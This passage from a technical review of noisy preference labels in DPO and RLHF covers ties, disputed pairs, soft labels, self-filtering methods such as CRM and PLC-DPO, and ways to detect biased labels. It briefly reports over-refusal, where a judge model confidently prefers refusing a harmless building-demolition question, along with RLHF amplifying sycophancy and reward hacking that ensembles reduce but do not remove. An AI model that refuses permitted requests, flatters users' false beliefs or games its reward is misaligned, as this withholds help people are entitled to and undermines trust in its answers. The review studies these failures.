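| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

A model trained only on clear pairs usually produced large margins on tied pairs too. Its margins on ties became small only after it was trained on some of them.

A model's own margins can still help filter data. For a summarization dataset without quality scores, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. Removing these pairs, about 15% of the data, improved the summaries.

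### Pairs whose loss fluctuates

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed CRM, trained a separate reward model on each of the robust, non-robust and ambiguous halves of HH-RLHF, then used each reward model to train a language model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the language models' answers, apparently to reference answers.

| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss (%) | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss (%) |
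|---|---|---|
| Robust half (lowest average loss) | 40.7 / 37.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 18.0 / 17.7 |
| Full dataset | 32.0 / 43.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 39.0 / 20.7 |
| Non-robust half (highest average loss) | 20.3 / 49.7 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 46.0 / 20.0 |
| Ambiguous half (most variable loss) | 25.3 / 27.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 58.7 / 18.0 |

The ambiguous half gave the worst result on helpfulness, with almost twice as many losses as wins. On harmlessness, it produced mostly ties, with slightly more wins than losses.

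These results are less informative about ambiguous pairs than the name suggests. The ambiguous half necessarily overlaps with at least one of the other two. A variable loss is also a doubtful sign that the choice between two responses was close. If a pair's margin stays between −0.2 and 0.2, its loss stays between 0.60 and 0.80 and hardly varies. If the model first ranks a pair against its flipped label and later memorizes that label, the margin may go from −2 to 2 and the loss from 2.13 to 0.13. The second pair would count as ambiguous, and the first probably would not.

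Some pairs in the ambiguous half look hard to rank. One compares a recipe for homemade pizza dough, which opens by congratulating the user on an engagement, with advice to buy the dough. But in another, a traveler asks for useful phrases, and the chosen list of greetings and questions looks clearly better than the rejected explanation of "you are welcome". The paper reports no result for the half with the steadiest losses, which would have shown whether dropping the ambiguous half helps.

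### Injected ties and PLC-DPO's tie option

PLC-DPO weighs whether each pair is correctly labeled, has its label flipped, or is a tie. To test it, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with randomly labeled pairs whose responses had equal scores. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same mixture, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Share of ties added | PLC-DPO | RE-PO |
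|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3 | 46.8 |
| 5% | 60.7 | 45.1 |
| 10% | 59.7 | 44.9 |
| 20% | 64.4 | 51.3 |
| 30% | 68.5 | 51.6 |

PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO, the baseline, rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, with a small dip at the 10% level. Some of this rise probably occurred because DPO itself got worse. RE-PO's win rate also rose by about 5 points, even though it has no tie option.

The tie option itself seems to contribute little to the result. Cho and colleagues took a model trained without added ties and computed its weights on the 30% mixture.

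| Option | Average weight, added ties | Average weight, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.711 | 0.789 |
| Flip | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Tie | 0.094 | 0.084 |

The flip weight rose by 0.067 and the tie weight by only 0.010, so PLC-DPO handled ties mostly by shifting weight from the recorded label to its reverse. The gradients from the two labels then partly cancel, much as they do with a soft label.

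An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, supports the same conclusion. Removing the tie option lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks by 1.4 points, from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option lowered it to 51.6%. Without the tie option, win rates fell slightly on all four benchmarks, but the drop on Vicuna was a single win out of 80. The researchers also reported only the benchmarks with the clearest trends, and results from a single training run can vary by more than 1.4 points. They ran the ablation without added ties, so it doesn't show how much the tie option helps when ties are common.

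Cho and colleagues also computed tie weights on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair.

| Human judgments | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is right, and with this many pairs the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are too small to matter much in training, since moving an extra 0.019 of the weight to the tie option changes a pair's pull by less than 0.04. The tie weight is also a poor predictor of whether an individual pair is a tie. On the mixture with 30% added ties, a randomly chosen tie had a higher tie weight than a randomly chosen other pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both sets of weights followed bell curves of equal width, about 40% of the pairs in the top 30% by weight would be ties.

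### Why people disagree, and whether reward models notice

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CRM, studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

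In samples of these pairs, the amount of detail was a cause in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, and prompts with several valid readings in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a response, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor, were a cause in 14% and 24%. Many pairs had more than one cause.

Small margins did not reliably identify these disputed pairs in tests of six ordinary reward models, including two large public ones. A disputed pair had a smaller margin than an agreed one in 40% to 49% of comparisons, which is slightly worse than guessing.

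The researchers got better results with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. When two responses have equal average scores, an ordinary margin is zero no matter how much the difference between them varies across people. This model's predictions depend on that variation. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will strongly prefer one response or the other.

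This model ranked disputed pairs above agreed ones 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model. A version that predicts the full distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Both versions did better than chance, but a developer who used them to drop disputed pairs would also drop many that people agree on.

Model judges also fail to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones, which affects the win rates used to compare training methods. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When people disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A training method that treats the two responses in such pairs as equally good could therefore get a lower win rate.

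### Soft labels from vote shares

When several people have judged a pair, the share of votes can serve as a soft label. If a share p prefers the chosen response, the loss is lowest at σ(m) = p, so a three-to-one vote gives a target margin of 1.1 and an even split gives zero. With a majority label, training would keep pushing σ(m) toward 1 for the three-to-one pair. Vote shares come from people, so unlike soft labels based on a model's estimates, they cannot reinforce the model's own errors.

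However, four votes give only a rough estimate of opinion. Even when people are evenly divided, all four voters will agree one time in eight, making the soft label 0 or 1.

Training on each annotator's label separately has nearly the same effect as training on a soft label, because the individual votes average out to the soft label. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with training on majority labels. On MultiPref, using separate labels lowered the average probability that the reward model gave to the response it favored from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most people called ties. The model became less confident overall but no better at recognizing disputes. Its accuracy on individual annotators' labels also fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8%.

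Soft labels also do less for the minority than the target suggests. According to a formula that Chen and colleagues discuss, ideal DPO training multiplies the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by

[p / (1−p)]^(1/β)

With a 75% vote share and β = 0.1, this is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the reference model produced both responses equally often, the trained model would almost never produce the one that a quarter of the people preferred, even though the margin takes their votes into account.

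### Pairs that win on one quality and lose on another

Even one person can have reasons to prefer each response. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in image generation. One picture may have better composition and the other better detail, but the label records only one winner. Training then rewards the winner's flaws along with its strengths, and other pairs may have the opposite effect.

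The Semi-DPO method keeps a label only if five existing reward models, which measure qualities such as beauty and fit to the prompt, all agree with it. Of 851,293 pairs in a public dataset, 176,999 passed, or about 21%. The other 79% of labels were not necessarily wrong, because if each model independently agreed with 73% of the labels, all five would agree with only 21%.

Semi-DPO trains on the pairs that passed and then uses the trained model to relabel the rest. An image generator works in many steps, from rough shapes to fine detail, and Semi-DPO labels each step separately if the model is confident enough. The labels for a pair can therefore favor one picture for its layout and the other for its texture.

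The project page for *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports that two rounds of relabeling raised the average ImageReward score from 0.57 to 0.82. But ImageReward, a model that scores images, was one of the five models used to choose the initial labels. The average score from MPS, which was not one of the five, also rose, from 13.04 to 13.51. On a benchmark that measures how well images match their prompts, Semi-DPO beat an image version of DPO by 4.3 points with an older generator and by 0.4 points with a newer one. These steps have no obvious equivalent for text models, though developers could collect separate labels for accuracy, length and tone.

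### Whose preferences disappear

Dropping or softening disputed pairs may hide a minority's views. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer brief answers, the rest prefer detailed ones, and four randomly chosen annotators judge each pair. How much of the remaining training signal favors brevity depends on how their votes are handled.

| Treatment | Share favoring brief answers |
|---|---|
| Soft labels from vote shares | 20% |
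| One annotator's label per pair | 20% |
| Majority vote, even splits dropped | 3% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 0.4% |

Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree would remove almost all evidence of the minority's preferences. The same objection applies to majority voting.

A single forced label also hides the minority. It preserves the 20% share across the dataset, but no individual pair shows that anyone disagreed. A method that looks for errors could mistake the minority's labels for random flips and remove them.

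Forced choices can even hide one person's doubts. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from inner conflict. Someone may be indifferent to whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but torn between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. A forced label looks the same in both cases. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

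Developers who know that a pair is disputed do not have to choose a side. Zhang and colleagues mention models that ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and policies of refusing whenever anyone thinks the model should. Both require knowing where people disagree, and a dataset with one forced label per pair does not record this.

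## Experiments on models that weight their own training data

When each pair has only one label, the easiest way to check the label is to compare it with the ranking of the model being trained. CRM, PLC-DPO and several other methods use this comparison to decide which pairs to drop, down-weight or reverse. They risk reinforcing the model's errors, because they can discount the labels that contradict those errors and then train the model on the rest. Few experiments test this directly. Of the most relevant ones, some compare models that filter their own data with models that filter data for each other. Others remove a method's safeguards or measure how often confident judgments are correct.

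### How filtering can strengthen a shortcut

The problem is older than preference training. In pseudo-labeling, a model trains on labels it assigned to new examples, so it can learn its own mistakes. Arazo and colleagues studied this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020). Zhang and colleagues, who proposed CRM, cite that paper when they warn that a reward model that filters pairs by its own loss will have the same bias. Preference labels come from outside the model, but letting the model choose which ones to use can have a similar effect.

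Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses. The longer response is truly better in 700 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300, and random errors reverse 10% of the labels in each group. A model has learned to always pick the longer response, and a filter removes every pair whose label differs from the model's choice.

| | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Share favoring the longer response |
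|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 66% |
| Removed | 340 | 270 | 70 | 21% | 0% |
| Kept | 660 | 630 | 30 | 4.5% | 100% |

The filter removes 340 labels, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones, and cuts the error rate by more than half. But the other 270 were correct, and they were the only evidence of when a shorter answer is better. Every remaining pair rewards length, so the filtered data has a stronger length bias, which an audit that only counted errors would not detect.

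Down-weighting contradicted labels instead of removing them can have the same result, but more slowly. Suppose the model first fits all 1,000 labels by length alone, which gives the longer response a 66% probability of being preferred. In each later round, it weights every label by the probability it gave that label in the previous round, then fits the labels again. The probability rises to 79%, 88%, 93% and 96% over four rounds without any new evidence about length.

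Forward correction avoids this runaway because it accounts for the flip rate. With the correct rate of 10%, the estimate settles at the true 70%. Even if the model starts at 99%, the next round lowers the estimate to 97%, and later rounds continue toward 70%. So a model can use its own predictions without becoming ever more certain, provided the rule assumes the correct flip rate. The model in this example would still rank every pair by length, because length is its only input.

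### Filtering by its own loss or by a peer's

Zhang and colleagues tested self-filtering with a variant of CRM in which each reward model dropped the pairs with the highest loss under its own scores instead of a peer's. They trained the models on HH-RLHF and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels flipped | Plain training | Filtering by own loss | Full CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
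| 20% | 65.8 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| 40% | 64.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 |

On these data, the model that filtered by its own loss scored 3 to 5 points higher than plain training, which accepts every label, and about 6 points lower than full CRM, which uses peer review.

It is harder to tell whether self-filtering itself helped or hurt, because CRM also uses a curriculum that sorts pairs from easy to hard. With 40% of labels flipped, plain training scored 64.4, the self-filtering variant scored 67.6, and a variant without peer filtering scored 71.5, presumably because of the curriculum. Zhang and colleagues say only that the self-filtering variant uses its own feedback in place of a peer's, not whether it kept the curriculum. If it did, self-filtering lowered the score from 71.5 to 67.6, which is the kind of harm self-confirmation would cause. If it did not, self-filtering should be compared with plain training,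 and it raised the score from 64.4 to 67.6. The first reading fits their description somewhat better, since they mention changing only the source of the feedback.

At that flip rate, full CRM beats plain training by 10 points and the variant without peer filtering beats it by 7, so most of CRM's advantage there comes from something other than peer filtering. Better detection of flipped labels probably explains only part of the remaining 3 points, because a plainly trained model's loss was already almost as good at finding them as a CRM model's loss.

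A robotics experiment gives the same ranking. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, trained simulated robot arms from comparisons between short clips of the arm's movements. They labeled each pair using the simulator's true reward, then flipped 40% of the labels, so they knew which ones were wrong. TREND trains three reward models in a ring, and each one passes the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss to the next. On a hammering task, the ring had the highest success rate, models that selected their own low-loss pairs came second, and a method without filtering came last. TREND also learns from a few expert demonstrations, which may explain part of its lead over the unfiltered method.

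About 80% of the labels the ring selected on this task were correct, up from 60% in the full data. Out of every 100 pairs, it therefore kept about 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, and removed 12 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. This was much better than in the length example, where the filter removed almost four correct labels for each wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also tested TREND on real labeling errors instead of injected ones, by having Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model that can interpret images, compare the clips. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for training on the unfiltered labels and 40% when a demonstration was added. On the other two tasks, the error rate was as high as 50%, and both approaches struggled. Peer selection can evidently work on a model's real labeling errors, but it still needs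 most of the labels to be correct.

### Removing PLC-DPO's safeguards

PLC-DPO relies more on the model's judgment than a filter does, because it can train against a label. Its safeguards include the warm-up on plain DPO and a gate that limits uncertain corrections. Cho and colleagues measured what each part contributes by training reduced versions of the method on UltraFeedback's original labels with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the average win rate against DPO on four benchmarks.

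| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0 |
| Without standardized margins | 57.5 |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4 |
| Rescaled margins only | 51.2 |
| Without warm-up and gate | 48.9 |

Without the warm-up and the gate, PLC-DPO did slightly worse than the DPO baseline, probably because it measures each margin relative to the others. Early in training, the standard deviation of the margins might be only 0.001. A margin 0.002 below average would then be two standard deviations low, and PLC-DPO could reverse the label even though the difference is almost certainly noise. PLC-DPO sets a minimum for the standard deviation, which limits this effect.

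The ablation removed both safeguards, the warm-up and the gate, together, but another test suggests that the warm-up matters less. In that test, Cho and colleagues varied only the length of the warm-up on the larger Qwen2.5-7B and averaged win rates over three benchmarks.

| Share of training used as warm-up | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57.9 |
| 3% | 61.6 |
| 7% (default) | 58.3 |
| 15% | 64.4 |
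| 30% | 59.1 |

Removing the warm-up lowered performance by 0.4 points, which is well within the variation between training runs, and the figures show no steady trend. The gate remained in place throughout and may have held back the early corrections by itself. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used different models and partly different benchmarks.

Giving less weight to uncertain pairs produced a win rate of 53.4, well below the full method's 59.0. Reversing labels, the step that depends most on the model being right, seems to provide much of the benefit. In the tests with the larger model, the win rate was also highest, at 62.4, when the researchers let the corrected loss make up as much as 95% of the total, compared with 55.0 when they capped its share at 25%. These results appear to support trusting the model, but they depend on the judge that decided the comparisons.

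### What the detection scores can establish

Cho and colleagues also checked whether PLC-DPO could identify labels that they had flipped at random. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. PLC-DPO scored 0.731 with 20% of labels flipped.

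They then extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. If early mistakes had locked the model into wrong classifications, a later start should have changed which labels it singled out. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, while the average win rate rose from 71.0 to 73.6. In any case, the first fifth of training contained only 1.9% of the total correction weight. These results are good evidence against one form of self-confirmation, in which accidents in the first steps determine later classifications. They are much weaker evidence against self-confirmation driven by a bias in the labels, because a longer warm-up gives the model more time to learn that bias.

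A score of 0.73 would also be too low for outright relabeling. Suppose the flip weights of flipped and unflipped pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, and a developer reverses the 20% of labels with the highest weights. About 42% of these would be real flips, so for every 100 pairs the developer would correct about 8 labels and spoil about 12, raising the error rate from 20% to 23%. Some of the spoiled labels may have been wrong in the original dataset, so the true result could be better. PLC-DPO reduces this risk by mixing its correction with plain DPO.

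AUROC also does not show what a model bases its judgment on. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the rule "flag every label that favors the shorter response" catches 70% of the flipped labels and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Its AUROC is 0.70, nearly as high as PLC-DPO's. The rule would score lower on a dataset where length predicts quality less well, and nothing in the paper indicates that PLC-DPO works this way. But a developer could not tell from the AUROC alone whether a model uses the content of the responses or only their length.

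The scores fell sharply when Cho and colleagues placed the flips on pairs they call hard.

| Labels flipped on hard pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.59 |

A score below 0.5 could occur if many of the flipped labels were on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, because flipping a correct label on such a pair makes it agree with the model's mistake. The method would then leave these new errors in place and apply its corrections to other pairs.

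### How well confidence predicts accuracy

The case for using confidence is strongest when the model has not learned from the labels it is judging. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, asked language models to pick the better of two responses with a single token, A or B. They defined confidence as

c = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

If the two probabilities add to one, the confidence equals the size of the margin, so a confidence of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for the chosen answer. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose steadily with confidence on three preference datasets covering general requests, code and mathematics. Six other models from several developers showed the same overall trend on these datasets and on two benchmarks.

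Their own system, CAMEL, uses this pattern to save computation. If its confidence is at least 5, it gives a verdict immediately. Otherwise, it writes out a comparison of the responses before deciding. The table shows how often the immediate verdict was wrong. RM-Bench tests whether models can make fine distinctions and avoid being swayed by superficial style, while JudgeBench consists of difficult questions with objectively correct answers.

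| Benchmark | Share of pairs with confidence of 5 or more | Errors among these | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 59% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 34% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

On all three benchmarks, the model's confident verdicts were much more reliable than its uncertain ones, but it was still far too confident. If its probabilities had been accurate, at most 0.7% of the verdicts with a confidence of 5 or more would have been wrong. The actual error rates were between 4 and 34 times as high.

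For label correction, the relevant question is how often the label is wrong when a confident model contradicts it. This depends on the error rates of both. If the model is wrong with probability e and the label is wrong with probability ε, independently of each other, the share of disagreements in which the label is at fault is

ε(1−e) / [ ε(1−e) + e(1−ε) ]

The next table applies this formula to CAMEL's confident verdicts.

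| Model's error rate taken from | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78% | 89% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 64% |
| JudgeBench | 27% | 46% |

Reversing the labels that the model contradicts would remove most of the errors on pairs like those in RewardBench, but it would do more harm than good on pairs like those in JudgeBench, even if a fifth of the labels were wrong. The calculation counts every disagreement with a benchmark as the model's mistake, so errors in the benchmarks would make the model seem less accurate than it is. It also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the labeling errors, which is doubtful when the model has learned from the same labelers.

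The model's confident mistakes also follow patterns. Zhu and colleagues describe a user asking how best to destroy an old building on their own property. One response refuses, and the other explains permits, hazardous materials and professional demolition. The model chose the refusal with a confidence of 5.62. In another case, it chose a loose list of ideas for dough and cheese over a set of usable recipes, with a confidence of 6.87. If a model that makes such mistakes filtered its own training data, it would tend to drop labels favoring responses like the demolition advice and the recipes. The remaining data would then teach it to refuse harmless requests and prefer breadth to usefulness.

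Asking the same model to think again does not reliably expose such habits. When forced to reflect on its confident mistakes, CAMEL corrected 16% of them on RewardBench, 44% on RM-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. It repeated its verdict on both the building and the recipes. In a chemistry problem where its confidence was even higher, at 7.50, it redid the arithmetic and found the error. In these three examples, reflection fixed the mistake that could be checked by calculation, but not the two that came from the model's own standards.

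CAMEL uses confidence more cautiously than PLC-DPO, since low confidence triggers further reasoning and does not change any labels. Its results support using confidence to choose which pairs to examine more closely. They give weaker support to reversing labels, especially on hard pairs.

### When agreement is weak evidence

A second model can catch errors that the first one misses, but only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and each of two models ranks 80% of pairs correctly. If one model contradicts a label, the label is wrong 31% of the time. If both contradict it and their errors are independent, the figure rises to 64%. If they make the same errors, it stays at 31%.

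The peer models in these experiments are usually very similar. The two reward models in CRM's main comparison start from the same base model and train on the same labels. The three in TREND differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. As in co-teaching generally, such differences help with randomly flipped labels but do little against a preference for length that is present throughout the dataset or comes from the base model.

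Averaging the scores of several reward models has the same limitation. It does not remove errors that all the models learned from the wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues combined two independently trained reward models at test time, the combination scored 68.8 on RewardBench, compared with 66.5 for a single model and 76.4 and 77.6 for the two peers trained with CRM. In the robotics experiment, the unfiltered method already used an ensemble of three reward models but failed completely on a button-pressing task with 40% of labels flipped. Exchanging selected pairs raised the success rate to about 40%. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in its reward model, but do not eliminate it, because the members can share the same flaws.

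The frozen reference model in DPO is no more independent, although Cho and colleagues list it among PLC-DPO's protections against self-confirmation. They acknowledge that the two models can share errors, and these errors are hard to detect because the margin depends only on how the models' probability ratios differ. If both models assign a long, wrong answer 20 times the probability of a short, correct one, the ratios cancel and the margin, which is supposed to reveal errors, is zero.

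Cho and colleagues also compared PLC-DPO's flip weights with the judgments of a separate reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's labels, and the flip weights predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. The paper calls this reward model independent, and it was not used in training, but it appears to be the same Skywork model that judges most of the paper's win rates. PLC-DPO thus tends to reverse the labels that the judge rejects, and the judge then prefers the resulting answers. That would happen if the labels were wrong, but also if the judge and the trained model merely favored the same kinds of answers.

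As a partial check, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared answers from the same Qwen2.5-7B models on all 80 Vicuna prompts and 200 of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. The table gives win rates against DPO.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 61.4 | 56.8 | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| ROPO | 58.9 | 56.5 | 71.9 | 55.0 |
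| γ-PO | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

PLC-DPO still came first when Claude was the judge, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the Skywork judge. But its lead over DPO shrank from 27 points to 11 on Vicuna and from 11 to 7 on AlpacaEval 2. Sampling error could explain some of the change, as could ties, which pull the results toward 50%. Some of the original lead may also have reflected biases specific to the Skywork model. Claude is also a language model, so both judges may share biases with the trained model, such as a preference for longer answers, which would raise its win rate under both.

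## Experiments with systematically biased labels

No method can find systematic labeler bias from the labels alone, because a shared bias and a real preference can produce the same data. Researchers who try to remove a bias therefore use outside information, such as a small trusted dataset, a judge that checks for known biases, or a benchmark, and their results depend heavily on that source.

### Why the labels cannot reveal a shared bias

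Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of one flattering and one accurate response, and 600 of the labels favor the flattering response. The conditions in each row below would produce these labels.

| True preference for the accurate response | Share of these preferences that labelers reverse | Labels favoring flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 43% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, people want flattery and every label is correct, whereas in the last row nobody wants flattery and 600 labels are wrong. We could not tell which row is right by collecting more labels.

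A model that fits these labels perfectly learns to favor flattery, and small-loss selection would discard the correct labels as errors. A developer who compares methods by their accuracy on held-out labels from the same annotators would choose the biased model, because a model that always picks the flattering response matches 60% of those labels, while one that always picks the accurate response matches 40%.

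### How a slight bias grows during optimization

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such labels make a language model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. They consider "mixed pairs", in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic for a prompt is

B = average of log [ P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins) ]

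where P describes the labelers' choices and the average covers mixed pairs drawn from the language model before preference training. If the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Shapira and colleagues prove that if a reward model can match the labelers' preferences exactly, it gives agreeing responses a higher average score exactly when B is positive. Light optimization against that reward then makes agreement more common.

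RLHF can greatly amplify a bias in the labels. Suppose a language model endorses a false claim 10% of the time, and labelers prefer agreeing responses to correcting ones in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.41 higher than every correcting one. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, and the model then endorses the claim 86% of the time.

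The sign of B depends on how large each win or loss is, as well as on the number of wins. If the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, B is slightly negative, at −0.09, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Under strong optimization, the average score matters less and the highest scores matter more, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if B is negative.

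To measure how often reward models favor sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. These tests measure the reward models, not the labels used to train them, and a reward model may also prefer a false answer because it has not learned the fact.

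Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the bias may be worst when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to favor answers that agree with it. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41 points. Applying it requires a way to detect which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them, and the preference labels provide neither piece of information.

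### Finding biased labels with a trusted set

Min and colleagues tested whether a small trusted set could take the place of that knowledge. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on the trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Retraining the model once for every pair would answer the question directly but cost far too much, so the method uses an approximation:

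influence = −(gradient on trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient on training pair)

Each gradient measures how the loss changes with the model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss and determines how far a given gradient would move the parameters. A pair with positive influence raises the loss on the trusted set, so its label is suspect.

To see how this differs from confidence, suppose a reward model scores only length, adding half a point per 100 words. Suppose also that the trusted set contains one pair, in which the better response is 100 words shorter. With H set to 1 for simplicity, two possible training labels compare as follows.

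| Training label favors | Margin m | Probability the model gives the label | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response that is 100 words longer | 0.5 | 62% | +0.24 (harmful) |
| The response that is 100 words shorter | −0.5 | 38% | −0.39 (helpful) |

A method based on the model's confidence would suspect the second label. The influence function instead flags the first.

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF. In a random fifth of them, they made the longer response the chosen one, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, they used 15,000 pairs from the "helpful-online" part. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers reversed a label if the chosen response was less sycophantic than the other, but by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the labels. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B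 on each dataset and compared several ways to find the reversed labels. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) for each method, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from trusted pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
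| Distance from nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The model's own confidence was only slightly better than guessing at detecting biased labels. Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini, which read both responses and chose the more helpful one. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions caught 5 percentage points more of the length-biased labels and 15 points more of the sycophantic ones than GPT-4o did. Showing Gemini up to 50 examples instead of three did not improve its results.

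Even so, most flags are false alarms, because biased labels are rare. At the threshold that catches 80% of the reversed labels, the length detector also flags 34% of the other labels. Out of 15,000 pairs, it flags about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 others. For sycophancy, the corresponding counts are about 500 and 7,300. Some of the others may be errors from the original dataset.

The trusted set for length was simply 2,629 existing validation pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, with their original labels. When Min and colleagues instead used the pairs in which the chosen response was longer, the AUC fell to 0.202, meaning the method rated the reversed labels as more trustworthy than the rest. The choice of trusted set therefore determined which direction of preference the method treated as an error.

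Much of the detection may come from length alone. Every reversed label favors a longer response, so a rule that flags all labels favoring the longer response would catch them all. The validation data and the number of reversed labels suggest that the longer response was originally preferred in 57% to 67% of pairs. The rule would then have an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70, which is higher than the AUC for the model's confidence and not far below that for the influence functions.

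A trusted set can be small, since performance leveled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. But it has to resemble the training data. A set of 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, where users' requests are more varied and a newer model wrote the responses, gave an AUC of only 0.62 for length.

### Do the repairs improve the reward model?

When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original labels, the annotators found that 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs in the length test were mislabeled, as were 55 of the 100 in the sycophancy test. In one of these pairs, a user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen. The labeler chose a long, rambling and partly false answer over a two-sentence answer that gave the residence requirement and the processing time.

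Automatically reversing all 100 flagged labels would also have reversed the ones that the annotators confirmed, so the net gain would have been only nine correct labels in the length test and 19 in the sycophancy test. The flags are more useful as a list for people to check.

The researchers also reversed the most suspect labels in the altered datasets and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on validation pairs, grouped by whether the chosen response was shorter or longer, and less or more sycophantic.

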